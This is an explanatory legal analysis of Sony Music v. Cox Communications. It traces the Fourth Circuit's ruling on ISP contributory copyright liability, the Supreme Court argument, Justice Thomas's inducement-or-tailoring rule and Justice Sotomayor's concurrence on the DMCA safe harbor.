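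If Cox had raised the argument in time and Rushing had accepted it, the labels would probably have had to prove contributory liability again before a new jury, possibly for fewer songs. Cox could be liable only for infringement that happened after it had the required knowledge, so a song would not count if it was shared only by subscribers whose next infringement Cox could not have predicted. Because Cox forfeited the argument, O'Grady's ruling that it had the required knowledge stood for every subscriber and every work in the case.

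Marks and Blankman (2024), in *Infringement Policy Lessons From 4th Circ. Sony Music Ruling*, thought the court seemed sympathetic to Cox's legal positions but ruled against it for failing to preserve its arguments or build the necessary record. Other ISPs could still use the argument, because Rushing had not rejected it. Meltzer, Weslow and Rigizadeh (2024), in *Fourth Circuit Opens Door to Future ISP Defenses*, wrote that it was still unresolved whether notices of past infringement are enough. Their law firm had filed a brief supporting Cox for ISP trade groups.

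### Cox's objections on material contribution

Rushing next asked whether a reasonable jury could have found that Cox materially contributed to the infringement. She repeated O'Grady's point that Cox's service was necessary for every act of peer-to-peer infringement on its network.

Cox objected that its service had substantial lawful uses and was not designed to promote infringement. The Fourth Circuit had already rejected this defense in BMG's case, and one panel of the court cannot overrule another. According to the BMG opinion, liability under *Grokster* depended on whether a company supplied a product with the intent to cause infringement, however many lawful uses the product had. Knowing that a particular customer would infringe could be enough to show that intent.

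Cox warned that under this rule a business would be "automatically liable" for selling anything it knew a few customers might use to infringe. Rushing called this concern misplaced. The BMG decision had already held that general knowledge of infringement is not enough, so a company that sells photocopiers is not liable merely because it is sure some buyers will copy whole books.

This answer works well for companies that sell a product once and never hear about the buyer again. It helps a company with monthly subscribers less, because copyright owners can tell the company about specific infringement by sending notices. An ISP can avoid learning about its customers' infringement only by refusing to read the notices, and after the BMG decision a jury could find that refusal was willful blindness.

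Cox also argued that it had only failed to prevent infringement, not aided and abetted it. Rushing agreed that under *Grokster*, failing to act against infringement does not create liability without other evidence of intent. But she held that supplying a product to someone the supplier knows will use it to infringe is "exactly the sort of culpable conduct" that creates liability.

She gave two examples in which a supplier's knowledge is enough to show intent. The first, from the BMG opinion, is a company that leases a video recorder to a customer it knows will infringe. The second is from *United States v. Thompson*, a criminal case the Ninth Circuit decided in 2013. Lending a friend a hammer is innocent, but a lender who knows the friend will use it to break into a credit union's cash machine can be convicted of aiding and abetting bank larceny.

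Rushing then listed the evidence that Cox had done more than fail to prevent infringement. Cox had known of repeat infringement, traced it to specific accounts and kept serving them for the revenue, though it believed the infringement would continue. It had made its policy more lenient over time, and the jury could have read the emails as showing contempt for the law. The record also contained evidence of Cox's warnings and suspensions, but Rushing, like O'Grady, would not weigh it against the rest.

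Cox and Rushing were describing the same conduct. An ISP that does not disconnect a subscriber continues to supply internet access, so for a monthly service, failing to prevent infringement is little different from continuing to provide the means for it. Liability therefore depends almost entirely on what the ISP knows about the subscriber.

### The hammer and the household

The person who lends the hammer knows who the borrower is and what crime the borrower is about to commit. Cox usually knew much less, because a notice identified an account and not the person using it. According to the law firm Procopio, Justices Sotomayor and Jackson thought in 2026 that this gap was enough to defeat the labels' claim.

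In a family of four whose account has drawn three notices, one teenager may be responsible for all of them, and the parents may have stopped it after reading Cox's second warning. Cox does not know who shared the songs or whether that person will do it again. Cox is closer to a shop that rents a full set of tools by the month to a household with a member who once broke into a cash machine. The shop might be wise to ask questions, but it does not know that another break-in is coming, and the rest of the household needs the tools for ordinary work.

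The leased recorder is a better comparison because the lease, like an internet subscription, continues over time. The company can learn how the customer is using the machine and decide whether to renew. But the example still involves one customer whose plans the company knows, and losing a video recorder is far less serious than losing a household's internet connection.

Cox could have been nearly certain that someone in the fraternity house with 67 notices would infringe again. The Fourth Circuit's test is about particular *subscribers*, so this knowledge would count even if Cox could not identify the student responsible. Similarly, if three housemates ask to borrow a hammer and the lender is sure that one of them will use it on a cash machine, it hardly matters which one. The comparison also fits the customer in BMG's case who was upset at getting caught "after years of doing this".

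The analogy is weakest for the many accounts with only a few notices, because Cox had little basis for predicting whether those subscribers would infringe again. Under Rushing's standard, an ISP that can't tell whether a household will infringe again isn't liable, because it doesn't know that infringement is substantially certain. But Cox had forfeited that argument, so the labels never had to meet the standard account by account. Both of Rushing's examples involve someone who knows what will happen, but O'Grady had ruled only that Cox knew about past infringement. The emails helped show that Cox expected more infringement from the subscribers they discussed, but the verdict covered about 57,000 accounts.

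### Why the $1 billion award fell

The jury had found Cox liable on two grounds but made a single undivided award. When the Fourth Circuit reverses one of the grounds for such an award, its rule is to order a new trial on damages unless it is "reasonably certain" that the mistaken finding did not significantly influence the jury.

Rushing was not certain enough to keep the award, because the jurors had wrongly found that Cox had a direct financial interest in its subscribers' infringement. They had chosen the amount from a very wide range, using factors that included Cox's profits from the infringement, the expenses it had saved and the need to punish it. Without the mistaken finding, they might have weighed those factors differently. There was still a reasonable case for keeping the award, since both liability findings rested on the same conduct and the law set the same maximum for each.

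If the jurors mainly wanted to punish Cox, they might have awarded $1 billion anyway, based on the emails and their finding of willfulness. But the single round figure didn't show how much Cox's supposed profits had influenced them, so Rushing could not be reasonably certain that the influence was small.

Cox argued that the court should also throw out the contributory liability verdict because the two kinds of liability were intertwined. Rushing saw little support for this. Whether Cox made money from infringement is a different question from whether it helped people infringe, and a mistake about the first would not have greatly influenced the jury's answer to the second.

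Rushing therefore ordered a new trial on damages alone. She also upheld the finding that Cox's contributory infringement was willful, without discussing it separately, which kept the higher maximum for damages. The new jury could have awarded up to $1.5 billion, more than the original $1 billion. However, Rushing's opinion implied that Cox could try to prove to the new jury which recordings and compositions overlapped, which might have reduced the number of works counted.

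On March 5, 2024, Cox asked the full Fourth Circuit to reconsider material contribution and willfulness, according to Marks and Blankman. The labels asked the court to restore the $1 billion, arguing that Cox had waived its objection to the single award, much as it had forfeited its argument about knowledge. The court denied both requests on March 19, and no judge asked for a vote on whether the full court should hear the case. Cox then took the issues of contributory liability and willfulness to the Supreme Court, according to Nyarady and Parker's *Secondary Liability for Copyright Infringement At the Supreme Court* (2024).

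The damages retrial never took place. In March 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the finding of contributory liability, which left no damages for a new jury to assess. The appeals court had thrown out the $1 billion award more than two years earlier.

Some later accounts miss that the Fourth Circuit had already thrown out the $1 billion award. Greenspon and Nigri wrote in *Supreme Court Raises the Bar for Holding Internet Service Providers Responsible for User Copyright Infringement* that the Supreme Court had reversed a billion-dollar verdict that the appeals court "largely upheld". Ochoa (2026) also described the Court as rejecting the $1 billion verdict in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, but added that the Fourth Circuit had already ordered a retrial on damages. The mistake is easy to make because the official summary printed above the Supreme Court's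 opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, mentions the award and the Fourth Circuit's split decision on liability, but not that the Fourth Circuit threw out the award. Thomas mentioned that in a single sentence of the opinion itself.

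## Why did the Supreme Court rule for Cox?

The Supreme Court took Cox's appeal on June 30, 2025, agreeing to consider two questions. One was whether an ISP is contributorily liable if it keeps serving accounts after learning that people are using them to infringe copyright. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine Liability of Internet Service Providers* (2025), the answer could affect how ISPs deal with infringement, and in particular when they have to disconnect repeat infringers.

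The other question was what makes a contributory infringer willful. The jury's finding that Cox was willful had raised the maximum damages fivefold. Judge O'Grady had told the jurors that they could find Cox willful if it knew that its subscribers were infringing. Cox argued that the labels should have had to prove that Cox knew its own conduct was illegal, or recklessly disregarded a high risk that it was. Cox said it could not have known this, because no court at the time had held that an ISP must disconnect customers accused of infringement.

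### Cox's argument

Cox treated contributory infringement as copyright's version of aiding and abetting, the common law rule that makes a person liable for deliberately helping someone else commit a wrong. On this view, a copyright owner must prove that a company knew of the infringement and actively furthered it. Cox argued that keeping a customer connected is only a failure to stop infringement. It said that it sold everyone the same service on the same terms, and that knowing a particular customer would misuse the service made no difference.

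Cox relied heavily on two recent decisions outside copyright law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs accused social media companies of aiding a terrorist attack by letting ISIS and its supporters use their platforms. The Court ruled for the companies and said it knew of no duty requiring communications services to cut off customers who use them illegally. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court ruled for gun manufacturers that Mexico had accused of supplying dealers who sold to drug cartels. In both cases the Court said that an aider and abettor must take part in the wrongdoing and want it to succeed.

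The comparison with *Twitter* is imperfect. According to the Court's transcript of the December 1, 2025 argument, Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that the social media companies had not known of any particular conduct that led to the attack, whereas Cox had received notices about particular infringements. Cox's lawyer, Joshua Rosenkranz, answered that Cox was further removed in another way, because Twitter had its users' posts on its own servers, while Cox could not see what its customers were doing.

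Cox also warned that if it lost, damages of up to $150,000 per work would give ISPs a strong reason to disconnect any account as soon as someone accused it of piracy, cutting off everyone else who used the connection. Cox said that only Congress should impose a duty with such effects.

### The government and patent law

The federal government urged the Court to take Cox's appeal and to narrow the standard for contributory infringement, according to Patently-O's *USDOJ* (2025). Malcolm Stewart, a deputy solicitor general, argued for the government in December. He agreed with Cox about aiding and abetting and added an argument from patent law, the source of the Court's rule in the Betamax case.

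Congress has written secondary liability into the Patent Act. Section 271(b) makes anyone who actively induces infringement liable. Section 271(c) does the same for anyone who sells a component knowing that it was specially made to infringe a patent, if the component has no substantial lawful use. Stewart said that no provision covers a seller who merely knows that a particular buyer will use an ordinary product to infringe. He thought it would be odd for judges to invent such a rule for copyright when Congress had not adopted it for patents.

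Stewart made an exception for what he called "targeted assistance". If a company gives one person help that it gives nobody else, and knows that the person will use it to break the law, a court can reasonably infer that the company helped for that purpose. A dance hall owner who hires a band is one example. He didn't think a court could infer this when an ISP sells internet access to anyone who pays.

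### The labels' argument

Paul Clement, who had represented the government in *Grokster*, argued for the labels. He said that giving a specific known infringer the means to infringe is a classic form of material contribution if the supplier knows that more infringement is substantially certain. He argued that Cox differed from the maker of the Betamax because Cox served its customers continuously and received reports about them.

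Clement's main precedent came from trademark law. In *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), a case about generic drugs that pharmacists passed off as a branded product, the Court had said that a manufacturer can be liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows is infringing. Clement answered the objection that knowledge is not intent with a tort law rule that the Fourth Circuit had used against Cox. Under that rule, a person is treated as intending a result if they either want it or know it is substantially certain.

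Kagan told Clement that *Twitter* and *Smith & Wesson* had set a different standard. She drew three principles from them: the defendant must want the wrong to happen, doing nothing is not enough, and special help differs from treating a customer like everyone else. She said the labels failed on all three. Clement replied that the Court had no occasion in those cases to discard half of the common law's definition of intent.

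The labels argued that they had no other effective remedy. Clement borrowed a phrase from Judge Richard Posner, who had called suing individual infringers "a teaspoon solution to an ocean problem." He also said that without the threat of liability, ISPs would have no reason to negotiate with copyright owners or qualify for the safe harbor.

Clement argued that the higher damages depend on whether the subscribers acted willfully, because the Copyright Act ties those damages to willful infringement and the subscribers were the ones infringing. He compared Cox to an accomplice, whose punishment depends on whether the person he helped committed murder or manslaughter. Under his reading, an ISP could owe $150,000 per work even if it had reasonably believed it was allowed to keep the customer.

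### The outside briefs

Technology companies and civil liberties groups mostly supported Cox, while the entertainment and publishing industries mostly supported the labels. According to the US Supreme Court's docket, Google, X, the American Civil Liberties Union and the EFF filed briefs in early September 2025, when Cox's supporters had to file. The Motion Picture Association, music publishers, book publishers and several former members of Congress filed theirs in October.

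Altice and other ISPs supported Cox's petition in September 2024. According to IPWatchdog, they argued that the Fourth Circuit's decision conflicted with *Twitter*, in which the Court had treated the platforms' conduct as passive. The Authors Guild supported the labels. It argued that Cox differed from the maker of the Betamax because it had a continuing relationship with its customers, specific knowledge of repeat infringement and a clear ability to intervene. It also argued that Cox showed its intent by repeatedly choosing to protect its revenue.

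Law professors filed briefs on both sides. At the argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch cited one group's brief to suggest that the Fourth Circuit was wrong, and Clement answered that another group thought it was exactly right.

### Universities, hotels and households

Many of the justices' hardest questions for the labels were about connections shared by large numbers of people. Justice Samuel Alito asked what an ISP should do about a university with as many as 70,000 users. Clement said the ISP should talk to the university. Alito supposed that the university then identified a thousand students and cut them off, but another thousand started doing the same thing. "I just don't see how it's workable at all," he said.

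Clement pointed out that many hotels keep their guests' connections too slow for peer-to-peer downloading, and he said it would not be the end of the world if universities did something similar. In his rebuttal, Rosenkranz called a conversation "a terrible answer" for a company that needs to know its legal obligations and faces crushing damages if it gets them wrong.

Both sides cited figures on how much these shared connections mattered. Rosenkranz said that the 49 most-reported accounts included 15 regional ISPs, 10 universities and nine hotels. Clement objected that the chart with these numbers had never been in evidence, and said that 95% of the roughly 57,000 accounts in the case were residential. Both figures can be true, because large shared connections collect the most notices even if they are a small share of accounts. Alito's example of a university was therefore not typical of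 the labels' case. But under the labels' standard, an ISP could be liable for that university too, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the labels were asking the Court to trust them not to go after universities and hospitals.

Clement's main answer was that an ISP could have a separate policy for shared accounts and still qualify for the safe harbor. This would help only an ISP that stayed within the safe harbor, and Cox had not.

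Justice Sonia Sotomayor looked for a position between the two sides. Early on, she criticized Cox, telling Rosenkranz that it could have asked universities and apartment managers to act but had done nothing about many infringers. He replied that Cox had suspended accounts 67,000 times during the claim period, or about 3,000 times a month. Later she told Clement that the parties had put the Court "to two extremes". She could see how an ISP might contribute to infringement by a family of five, but not how it joined in infringement by one person in a region of 50,000. Clement said that the Court could define material contribution to exclude regional ISPs. She asked him for the definition, but he did not supply one, saying that it was hard to concede the point when nobody had tried the case on that basis.

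Gorsuch thought the problem extended to ordinary households. He said the Fourth Circuit had applied its test "in gross", without asking what Cox knew about individual users. Clement answered that the relevant person was the account holder, whom Cox also holds responsible for unpaid bills. He added that Cox had forfeited any argument about its knowledge of specific customers. Gorsuch was not persuaded that knowing someone in a group is infringing amounts to substantial certainty about any particular member.

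### How far would Cox's rule go?

The justices also tested Cox's position with hypothetical customers who plainly intended to infringe. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson described a man who tells Cox that he is addicted to infringing, has already been sued for it and intends to continue. Cox, the only ISP available at his new house, sells him a connection anyway. Rosenkranz said that Cox would not be liable. Alito then imagined a single-user account that draws 50 notices in six months, then 50 more after the ISP sends a feeble warning. Rosenkranz gave the same answer, saying that an ISP may have many reasons not to cut off a customer.

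Barrett asked whether Twitter would be liable if it knew that someone was using an account for child trafficking and left the account up. Rosenkranz called this a hard case and suggested that a court might someday make an exception for physical danger. He said that without such an exception, Twitter would not be liable for aiding and abetting. His answers were consistent, but they showed how little an ISP's knowledge would count under Cox's rule.

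Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked what would show that an ISP had the purpose of promoting infringement. Rosenkranz gave the examples of an "infringement hotline", an employee who teaches customers to install BitTorrent, and a tool that hides customers' addresses from firms like MarkMonitor. He also agreed with Kagan that, under Cox's rule, it would not matter whether an ISP was a good or bad corporate citizen.

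Gorsuch set out a narrower way to rule for Cox. The Court could say that contributory liability requires purpose and send the case back to the Fourth Circuit, which had mistakenly accepted knowledge instead. Alternatively, the Court could limit liability to the two forms in patent law, which would end the labels' claim. Stewart could accept either but preferred the second because ISPs could then get weak suits dismissed early, without the expense of a trial.

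If the Court adopted the purpose standard, Clement wanted a chance to meet it. He said there had to be some difference between a company that does its best to comply and one whose staff write "F the DMCA". The narrower ruling would have given the labels another chance to use Cox's emails.

Reporters disagreed about how the Court would rule. Bloomberg Law's *Justices Hunt for Middle Ground on Internet Liability ‘Extremes’* (2025) described the justices as uncomfortable with both sides' standards. Stohr (2025), in *Supreme Court Questions $1 Billion Music Piracy Suit Against Cox*, noted that the Court could return the case to the lower courts without ending it. Mann, in *Court seems dubious of billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, thought the justices were unlikely to accept the lower courts' outcome. In March the Court issued a broader ruling.

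### Thomas's rule

Justice Thomas began the legal analysis in his ten-page opinion by noting that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. He wrote that Congress usually says so when it wants such liability. He cited *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), in which the Court had refused to let investors sue for aiding and abetting under a securities law that did not mention it. Thomas did not propose to abolish the forms of secondary copyright liability that the Court had recognized in earlier cases, but he was "loath to expand such liability beyond those precedents".

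Thomas compared the Fourth Circuit's ruling with the Supreme Court's own decisions and concluded that it had created a new form of liability. The labels thought they were asking for nothing new, because lower courts had applied the material-contribution test since *Gershwin* in 1971.

He then stated the rule. The provider of a service is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use the service for infringement, and a copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways:

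- **Inducement:** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as the companies in *Grokster* did by promoting their software for that purpose.
- **Tailoring:** The service is not capable of "substantial" or "commercially significant" lawful uses. The Betamax passed this test because people could record programs to watch later.

The second half of the rule defeated the labels' claim because it allowed intent to be proved only by showing that Cox had induced infringement or tailored its service to it. Clement had also said that intent was necessary, but he wanted to prove it by showing that Cox knew further infringement was substantially certain. Thomas did not discuss that definition of intent, and under his rule it was irrelevant how certain Cox had been.

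Thomas found support in the Patent Act, as the government had urged. He matched inducement with section 271(b) and tailoring with section 271(c), and cited the Betamax decision, which described a "historic kinship" between patent and copyright law. The parallel makes his two categories look less arbitrary, since Congress chose similar ones for patents. But it does not prove that Congress wanted the same limits for copyright, where it wrote no such provisions.

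### Three precedents on knowledge

Thomas relied on three earlier decisions to show that knowledge alone is not enough for liability. The oldest was *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911), about a company that filmed *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold the film for public showing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans does not make the seller liable. Kalem still lost because it had advertised its films for the infringing use.

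Kavanaugh asked Clement why the labels' brief ignored Kalem v. Harper Brothers. Clement said the passage on knowledge was not part of the decision, because Holmes added that the Court did not need to go into such fine distinctions. That is a reasonable argument against treating the passage as binding precedent, although Kalem's advertising does fit Thomas's category of inducement.

Thomas also cited Justice Stevens's statement in the Betamax case that copyright law had no precedent for basing liability only on what a seller should know. He cited Justice Souter's footnote in *Grokster* as well, which said that failing to prevent infringement is not enough to make a company liable. The footnote is the closest to Cox's situation, because the labels complained that Cox had not disconnected subscribers. But neither decision involved a company that kept serving particular customers after receiving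 notices about them.

Thomas also read *Henry v. A.B. Dick Co.*, the 1912 patent case about ink that Judge Motz had used against Cox in BMG's case, differently from the Fourth Circuit. He cited it as an inducement case, in which the seller had acted with the "purpose and intent" that the buyer infringe.

The facts Stewart described at the argument favor Thomas's reading. The seller had gone to the buyer's office and told her to pour the seller's ink into an old jar from the patent holder, then throw the seller's jar away. That is much closer to coaching a customer to infringe than to continuing an internet subscription.

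### Applying the rule to Cox

The US Supreme Court rejected the claim against Cox in two paragraphs of its opinion. The labels had no evidence that Cox promoted infringement or marketed its service for that purpose. Cox had discouraged infringement by sending warnings, suspending service and terminating accounts. Its service was also not tailored to infringement, because Cox "simply provided Internet access", which people use for many other things.

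Thomas summarized the dispute over whether Cox's efforts had been sincere, with the 32 terminations and the employees' messages on one side and Cox's 98% figure on the other. He did not resolve it, and his rule did not require him to. The messages showed that Cox's staff did not want to lose paying customers, but not that they encouraged anyone to share music. Cox's warnings made its defense easier, but an ISP that sent none would also escape liability if it had done nothing to promote infringement, because failing to prevent infringement is not enough to make it liable.

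The ruling directly rejected the Fourth Circuit's central holding, that a company is culpable if it supplies a product to someone it knows will use the product to infringe. Thomas pointed out that the lower court had neither found inducement nor denied that Cox's service had substantial lawful uses. That left only Cox's knowledge, which he held could not support liability. It therefore no longer mattered that Cox had forfeited an argument about its knowledge in 2019.

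The status of material contribution is less clear. Ochoa wrote that the majority "seemingly rejected" the test of knowledge plus material contribution. The hedge is understandable, because Thomas never mentioned *Gershwin* or used the words "material contribution." But he wrote that the intent required for contributory liability can be shown *only* by inducement or tailoring, which leaves no room for the old test as a separate basis for liability, at least for companies that provide services.

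In this respect Thomas went further than Cox or the government had asked. Rosenkranz had said that Cox accepted material contribution as a basis for liability, as long as it involved an affirmative act to foster infringement. Stewart had asked the Court to make clear that its two categories applied only to generic products sold to a mass audience, so that targeted assistance to one person could still count. Thomas's introduction refers to a service provided "to the general public", but he stated the rule without that limit. A later court could read the introduction as limiting the rule to such services, or could treat the two categories as the only grounds for liability.

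He also did not use *Twitter* or *Smith & Wesson*, although Cox had built much of its case on them. He had hinted at his doubts in December, when he told Rosenkranz that *Twitter* was about "a totally different matter". By relying on copyright precedents and the Patent Act, he avoided defining aiding and abetting for other areas of law, a concern Barrett had raised at the argument.

Thomas ended by rejecting the labels' argument that the safe harbor would be pointless if ISPs were not liable for serving known infringers.

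### Nine votes for Cox, seven for the rule

All nine justices voted to reverse the Fourth Circuit. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Alito, Kagan, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined Thomas's opinion. Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept open other forms of liability, including aiding and abetting.

Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, called this disagreement narrow. Cox won under either view, but the difference could matter a great deal to an ISP that knew exactly who was infringing. Such an ISP might be liable under Sotomayor's approach, but Thomas's rule requires more than knowledge.

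The Court did not decide the second question it had taken up, whether Cox had been willful, because Cox was not liable and so owed no damages. Thomas mentioned the jury's finding of willfulness but did not discuss what willfulness means for a contributory infringer. The Court neither endorsed nor rejected O'Grady's approach to willfulness, which the Fourth Circuit had approved in BMG's case in 2018.

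## Do the precedents and the safe-harbor law support the Supreme Court's rule?

In a separate opinion joined by Justice Jackson, Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to Justice Thomas's rule that a copyright owner can prove the intent needed for contributory liability *only* by showing inducement or a service tailored to infringement. She argued that the Supreme Court's precedents had left open other ways to prove intent, and that the rule made the safe harbor useless. She would have applied the general law of aiding and abetting, under which she thought the labels still lost.

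### Where the word "only" came from

Thomas cited the Betamax case and *Grokster* for the Court's limit on secondary liability, and Sotomayor answered that neither case contains it. In the Betamax case, Justice Stevens wrote that the Copyright Act's silence about secondary liability did not rule it out, because nearly every area of law has some form of it. Sotomayor concluded that judges should look to those other areas when deciding how far copyright liability extends.

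*Grokster* gave her stronger support. Justice Souter explained that the Betamax rule only stops courts from presuming bad intent based on the design or sale of a product with lawful uses. Courts could still consider other evidence of intent and apply other theories of liability, including fault-based rules from the common law. Thomas cited *Grokster* throughout his opinion but never mentioned this passage.

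Thomas based his two categories on Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's concurrence in *Grokster*. Ochoa pointed out that she wrote for only three justices and never used the word "tailored". She said that liability "may be predicated" on either ground, but did not say these were the only ones. The precedents therefore support Thomas's two categories well, but give almost no support for excluding others.

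Thomas had a better argument for caution. The Copyright Act does not expressly provide for secondary liability, and in *Central Bank*, a securities case, the Court had refused to infer aiding-and-abetting liability from a statute that did not mention it. Sotomayor thought it was too late for this argument, because the Court had read secondary liability into the Copyright Act more than forty years earlier, in the Betamax decision. The Court is especially reluctant to overturn its interpretation of a statute, since Congress can amend the statute if it disagrees. Congress had instead built on the Betamax decision when it created the safe harbor in 1998.

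There is also some evidence that Congress accepted contributory liability before then. In 1976 it gave copyright owners the exclusive right "to authorize" copying and other uses of their works, as well as the right to do these things themselves. According to a House report that Ochoa quotes, the phrase would "avoid any question as to the liability of contributory infringers". The report gave the example of a person who lawfully acquires a film and rents it out for unauthorized public showings.

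Clement relied on the phrase when he argued for the labels in December. Justice Gorsuch replied that Congress still had not defined how far secondary liability goes, which he took as a reason for caution. The 1976 law does show that Congress expected contributory liability to exist. But someone who rents out a film for illegal showings supplies it for that purpose, so the example is little help in judging an ISP that keeps serving a subscriber it has warned.

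The ruling also appears to end the fifty-year-old material-contribution test from *Gershwin*. Ochoa noted that every federal appeals court to consider the question had adopted the test. He called the majority opinion "nothing more than assertion" because Thomas did not discuss those decisions, the intent of Congress or public policy. Thomas also did not address the difference between a single sale and a continuing service.

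Laura Heymann, a law professor who co-wrote an outside brief in the case, thought the result was right but the reasoning thin. In Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026), she noted that the four pages of legal discussion cite no lower court except the Fourth Circuit. She wrote that Thomas did not explain how his two categories relate to each other, how they derive from the common law, or whether the rule covers goods as well as services. She also found that he cited the wrong section of the statute and twice wrongly implied that an ISP needs only a termination policy to qualify for the safe harbor.

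Heymann found *Gershwin*'s language hard to reconcile with the common law principles Souter used in *Grokster*, and she agreed that courts should focus on the defendant's intent. The Court therefore had good reasons to narrow the old test, but Thomas gave none, so lower courts have to guess whether citing *Gershwin* is now an error.

The Court's trademark law is also awkward for Thomas. Ochoa observed that the standard in *Inwood*, Clement's main precedent, is almost the same as the one Thomas rejected for copyright. It is broader, because it also covers a manufacturer that merely has "reason to know" of the infringement. Thomas did not mention *Inwood*, but he could have answered that Stevens considered trademark law in the Betamax case and found patent law the closer comparison, as Clement acknowledged at the argument.

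### Does the safe harbor still have a use?

Sotomayor also objected that the ruling upset the bargain behind the safe harbor. An ISP has a reason to earn protection from damages only if it could otherwise be liable.

Sotomayor illustrated the problem with a customer who walks into an ISP's store and says he needs a new connection because the town's other, "more scrupulous" ISP has cut him off after years of piracy. Under Thomas's rule, the new ISP can sign him up without risk. She added that Cox was now free to abandon its system of warnings and suspensions.

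Cox's lawyer, Rosenkranz, had conceded much of this. According to the Supreme Court's transcript, Justice Kagan asked him why anybody would care about getting into the safe harbor if there was no liability. He said that Congress had wanted to reassure ISPs when nobody knew what the law was. Kagan then asked whether the safe harbor would do anything if the Court adopted his rule, and he agreed that it would not.

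When Justice Barrett asked why Cox would keep sending warnings, Rosenkranz said the company was "a good corporate citizen". Stewart, arguing for the government, admitted that little economic incentive would remain, but he questioned whether that was a bad thing. He thought cutting off all internet access was far too broad a response to infringement.

Thomas answered the safe-harbor argument in one paragraph. He wrote that the DMCA merely gives ISPs new defenses and does not make them liable for serving known infringers. He also cited section 512(l), which preserves an ISP's other defenses.

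Analog's *Observations on Cox v. Sony* (2026), a post on a library copyright blog, welcomed this reasoning and compared the safe harbor with section 108 of the Copyright Act, which lets libraries make certain copies. In two cases, copyright owners argued that library copying outside section 108 must be infringement. The courts rejected this because section 108 does not limit libraries' fair-use rights.

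Thomas's reply defeats the claim that Cox must be liable because it lost the safe harbor. It does not fully answer Sotomayor, who argued that Congress had used the risk of liability under existing case law to get ISPs to act, and that Thomas had removed that risk. She never said that the DMCA created liability. Section 512(l) preserves whatever defenses an ISP has, but it doesn't specify how broad those defenses should be. The library comparison has the same weakness, because a library that copies books can be a direct infringer, and section 108 still protects it from that liability.

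The history of the statute offers a stronger answer to Sotomayor. Cotropia and Gibson (2026) argued in *Getting Online Copyright Right* that Congress meant the DMCA to give courts time to develop the law without ruining online companies in the meantime. Some courts in the 1990s had suggested that an online service could be liable for its users' infringement even if it knew nothing about it, so an ISP in 1998 had good reason to want protection. The safe harbor was therefore useful when Congress passed it, even if courts later decide that the danger was smaller than it looked.

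Sotomayor also relied on the principle that courts should try to give every part of a statute some effect. *Supreme Court Questions Broadband Provider Liability for User Misconduct*, an article from AEI, an American think tank, reported Cox's answer that the principle fits poorly here because the Copyright Act contains no claim for contributory liability. The justices were deciding the scope of a judge-made rule, so they were not reading any words out of the statute.

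Both sides can cite the legislative history. Jackson quoted a House report saying Congress wanted to "preserve strong incentives" for ISPs and copyright owners to cooperate, which suggests that the incentives already existed. Rosenkranz quoted a Senate report about leaving the law "in its evolving state", and said that no court at the time had ultimately held an ISP liable. Jackson answered that the evolving law had allowed liability in some circumstances.

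Clement cited a 1995 case against Netcom, a company much like an ISP. He said the court had rejected vicarious liability but accepted liability for material contribution. The court had only let that claim go forward, so Rosenkranz could also be right that nobody had yet held an ISP liable in the end.

Stewart pointed out that the DMCA's notice procedure is for companies that can remove infringing material, not for those that only provide connections. Ochoa thought the labels had tried to get around this distinction by sending Cox tens of thousands of notices, and that the Court should have said so. But the requirement to terminate repeat infringers does apply to ISPs like Cox, and notices are the most obvious way for them to identify those infringers.

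Rosenkranz may have conceded slightly too much. The safe harbor also protects ISPs from damages for vicarious liability, and appeals courts outside the Fourth Circuit can disagree with Judge Rushing about when an ISP profits from infringement. An ISP in California or New York therefore still has some reason to qualify for the safe harbor, though Sotomayor was right that the reason is now much weaker. The history of the safe harbor is fair evidence that Congress took contributory liability for ISPs seriously, but it does not show how much an ISP must know before it becomes liable.

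### Aiding and abetting after *Twitter* and *Smith & Wesson*

Sotomayor treated the labels' theory of material contribution as a form of aiding and abetting. She therefore turned to the two recent cases that Cox had relied on and Thomas had left out.

In *Twitter*, the plaintiffs alleged that the companies knew ISIS supporters used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies' algorithms promoted the group's content. The Court still found no aiding and abetting, because the companies gave ISIS no special treatment and the link between their conduct and the attack was weak.

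*Smith & Wesson* involved a federal law that shields gun makers from most suits over crimes others commit with their products. Mexico therefore had to allege that the manufacturers had taken part in illegal sales to traffickers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints much of Kagan's opinion for the Court.

Kagan had little doubt that illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not named the dealers who made those sales, or given any reason to think the manufacturers knew who they were. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers. Mexico's own complaint said the manufacturers treated honest and dishonest dealers alike.

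She contrasted both cases with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), about a mail-order pharmacy that sold morphine to a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. The doctor bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, when an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. He was buying at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his biggest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Court held that the pharmacy could be convicted because it had joined the doctor's scheme and stimulated his purchases.

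Cox was closer to Twitter than to the pharmacy. It sold infringers the same service as everyone else and did nothing to make them share more music. But Cox had contracts with these subscribers and notices about their particular accounts, while the gun manufacturers could not tell which dealers were breaking the law.

Sotomayor thought a defendant can be liable without giving special help or wanting the wrong to happen. Like Clement, she used the substantial-certainty definition of intent from the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the common law. Her example was someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. The giver can be liable for aiding the shooting without wishing anyone harm.

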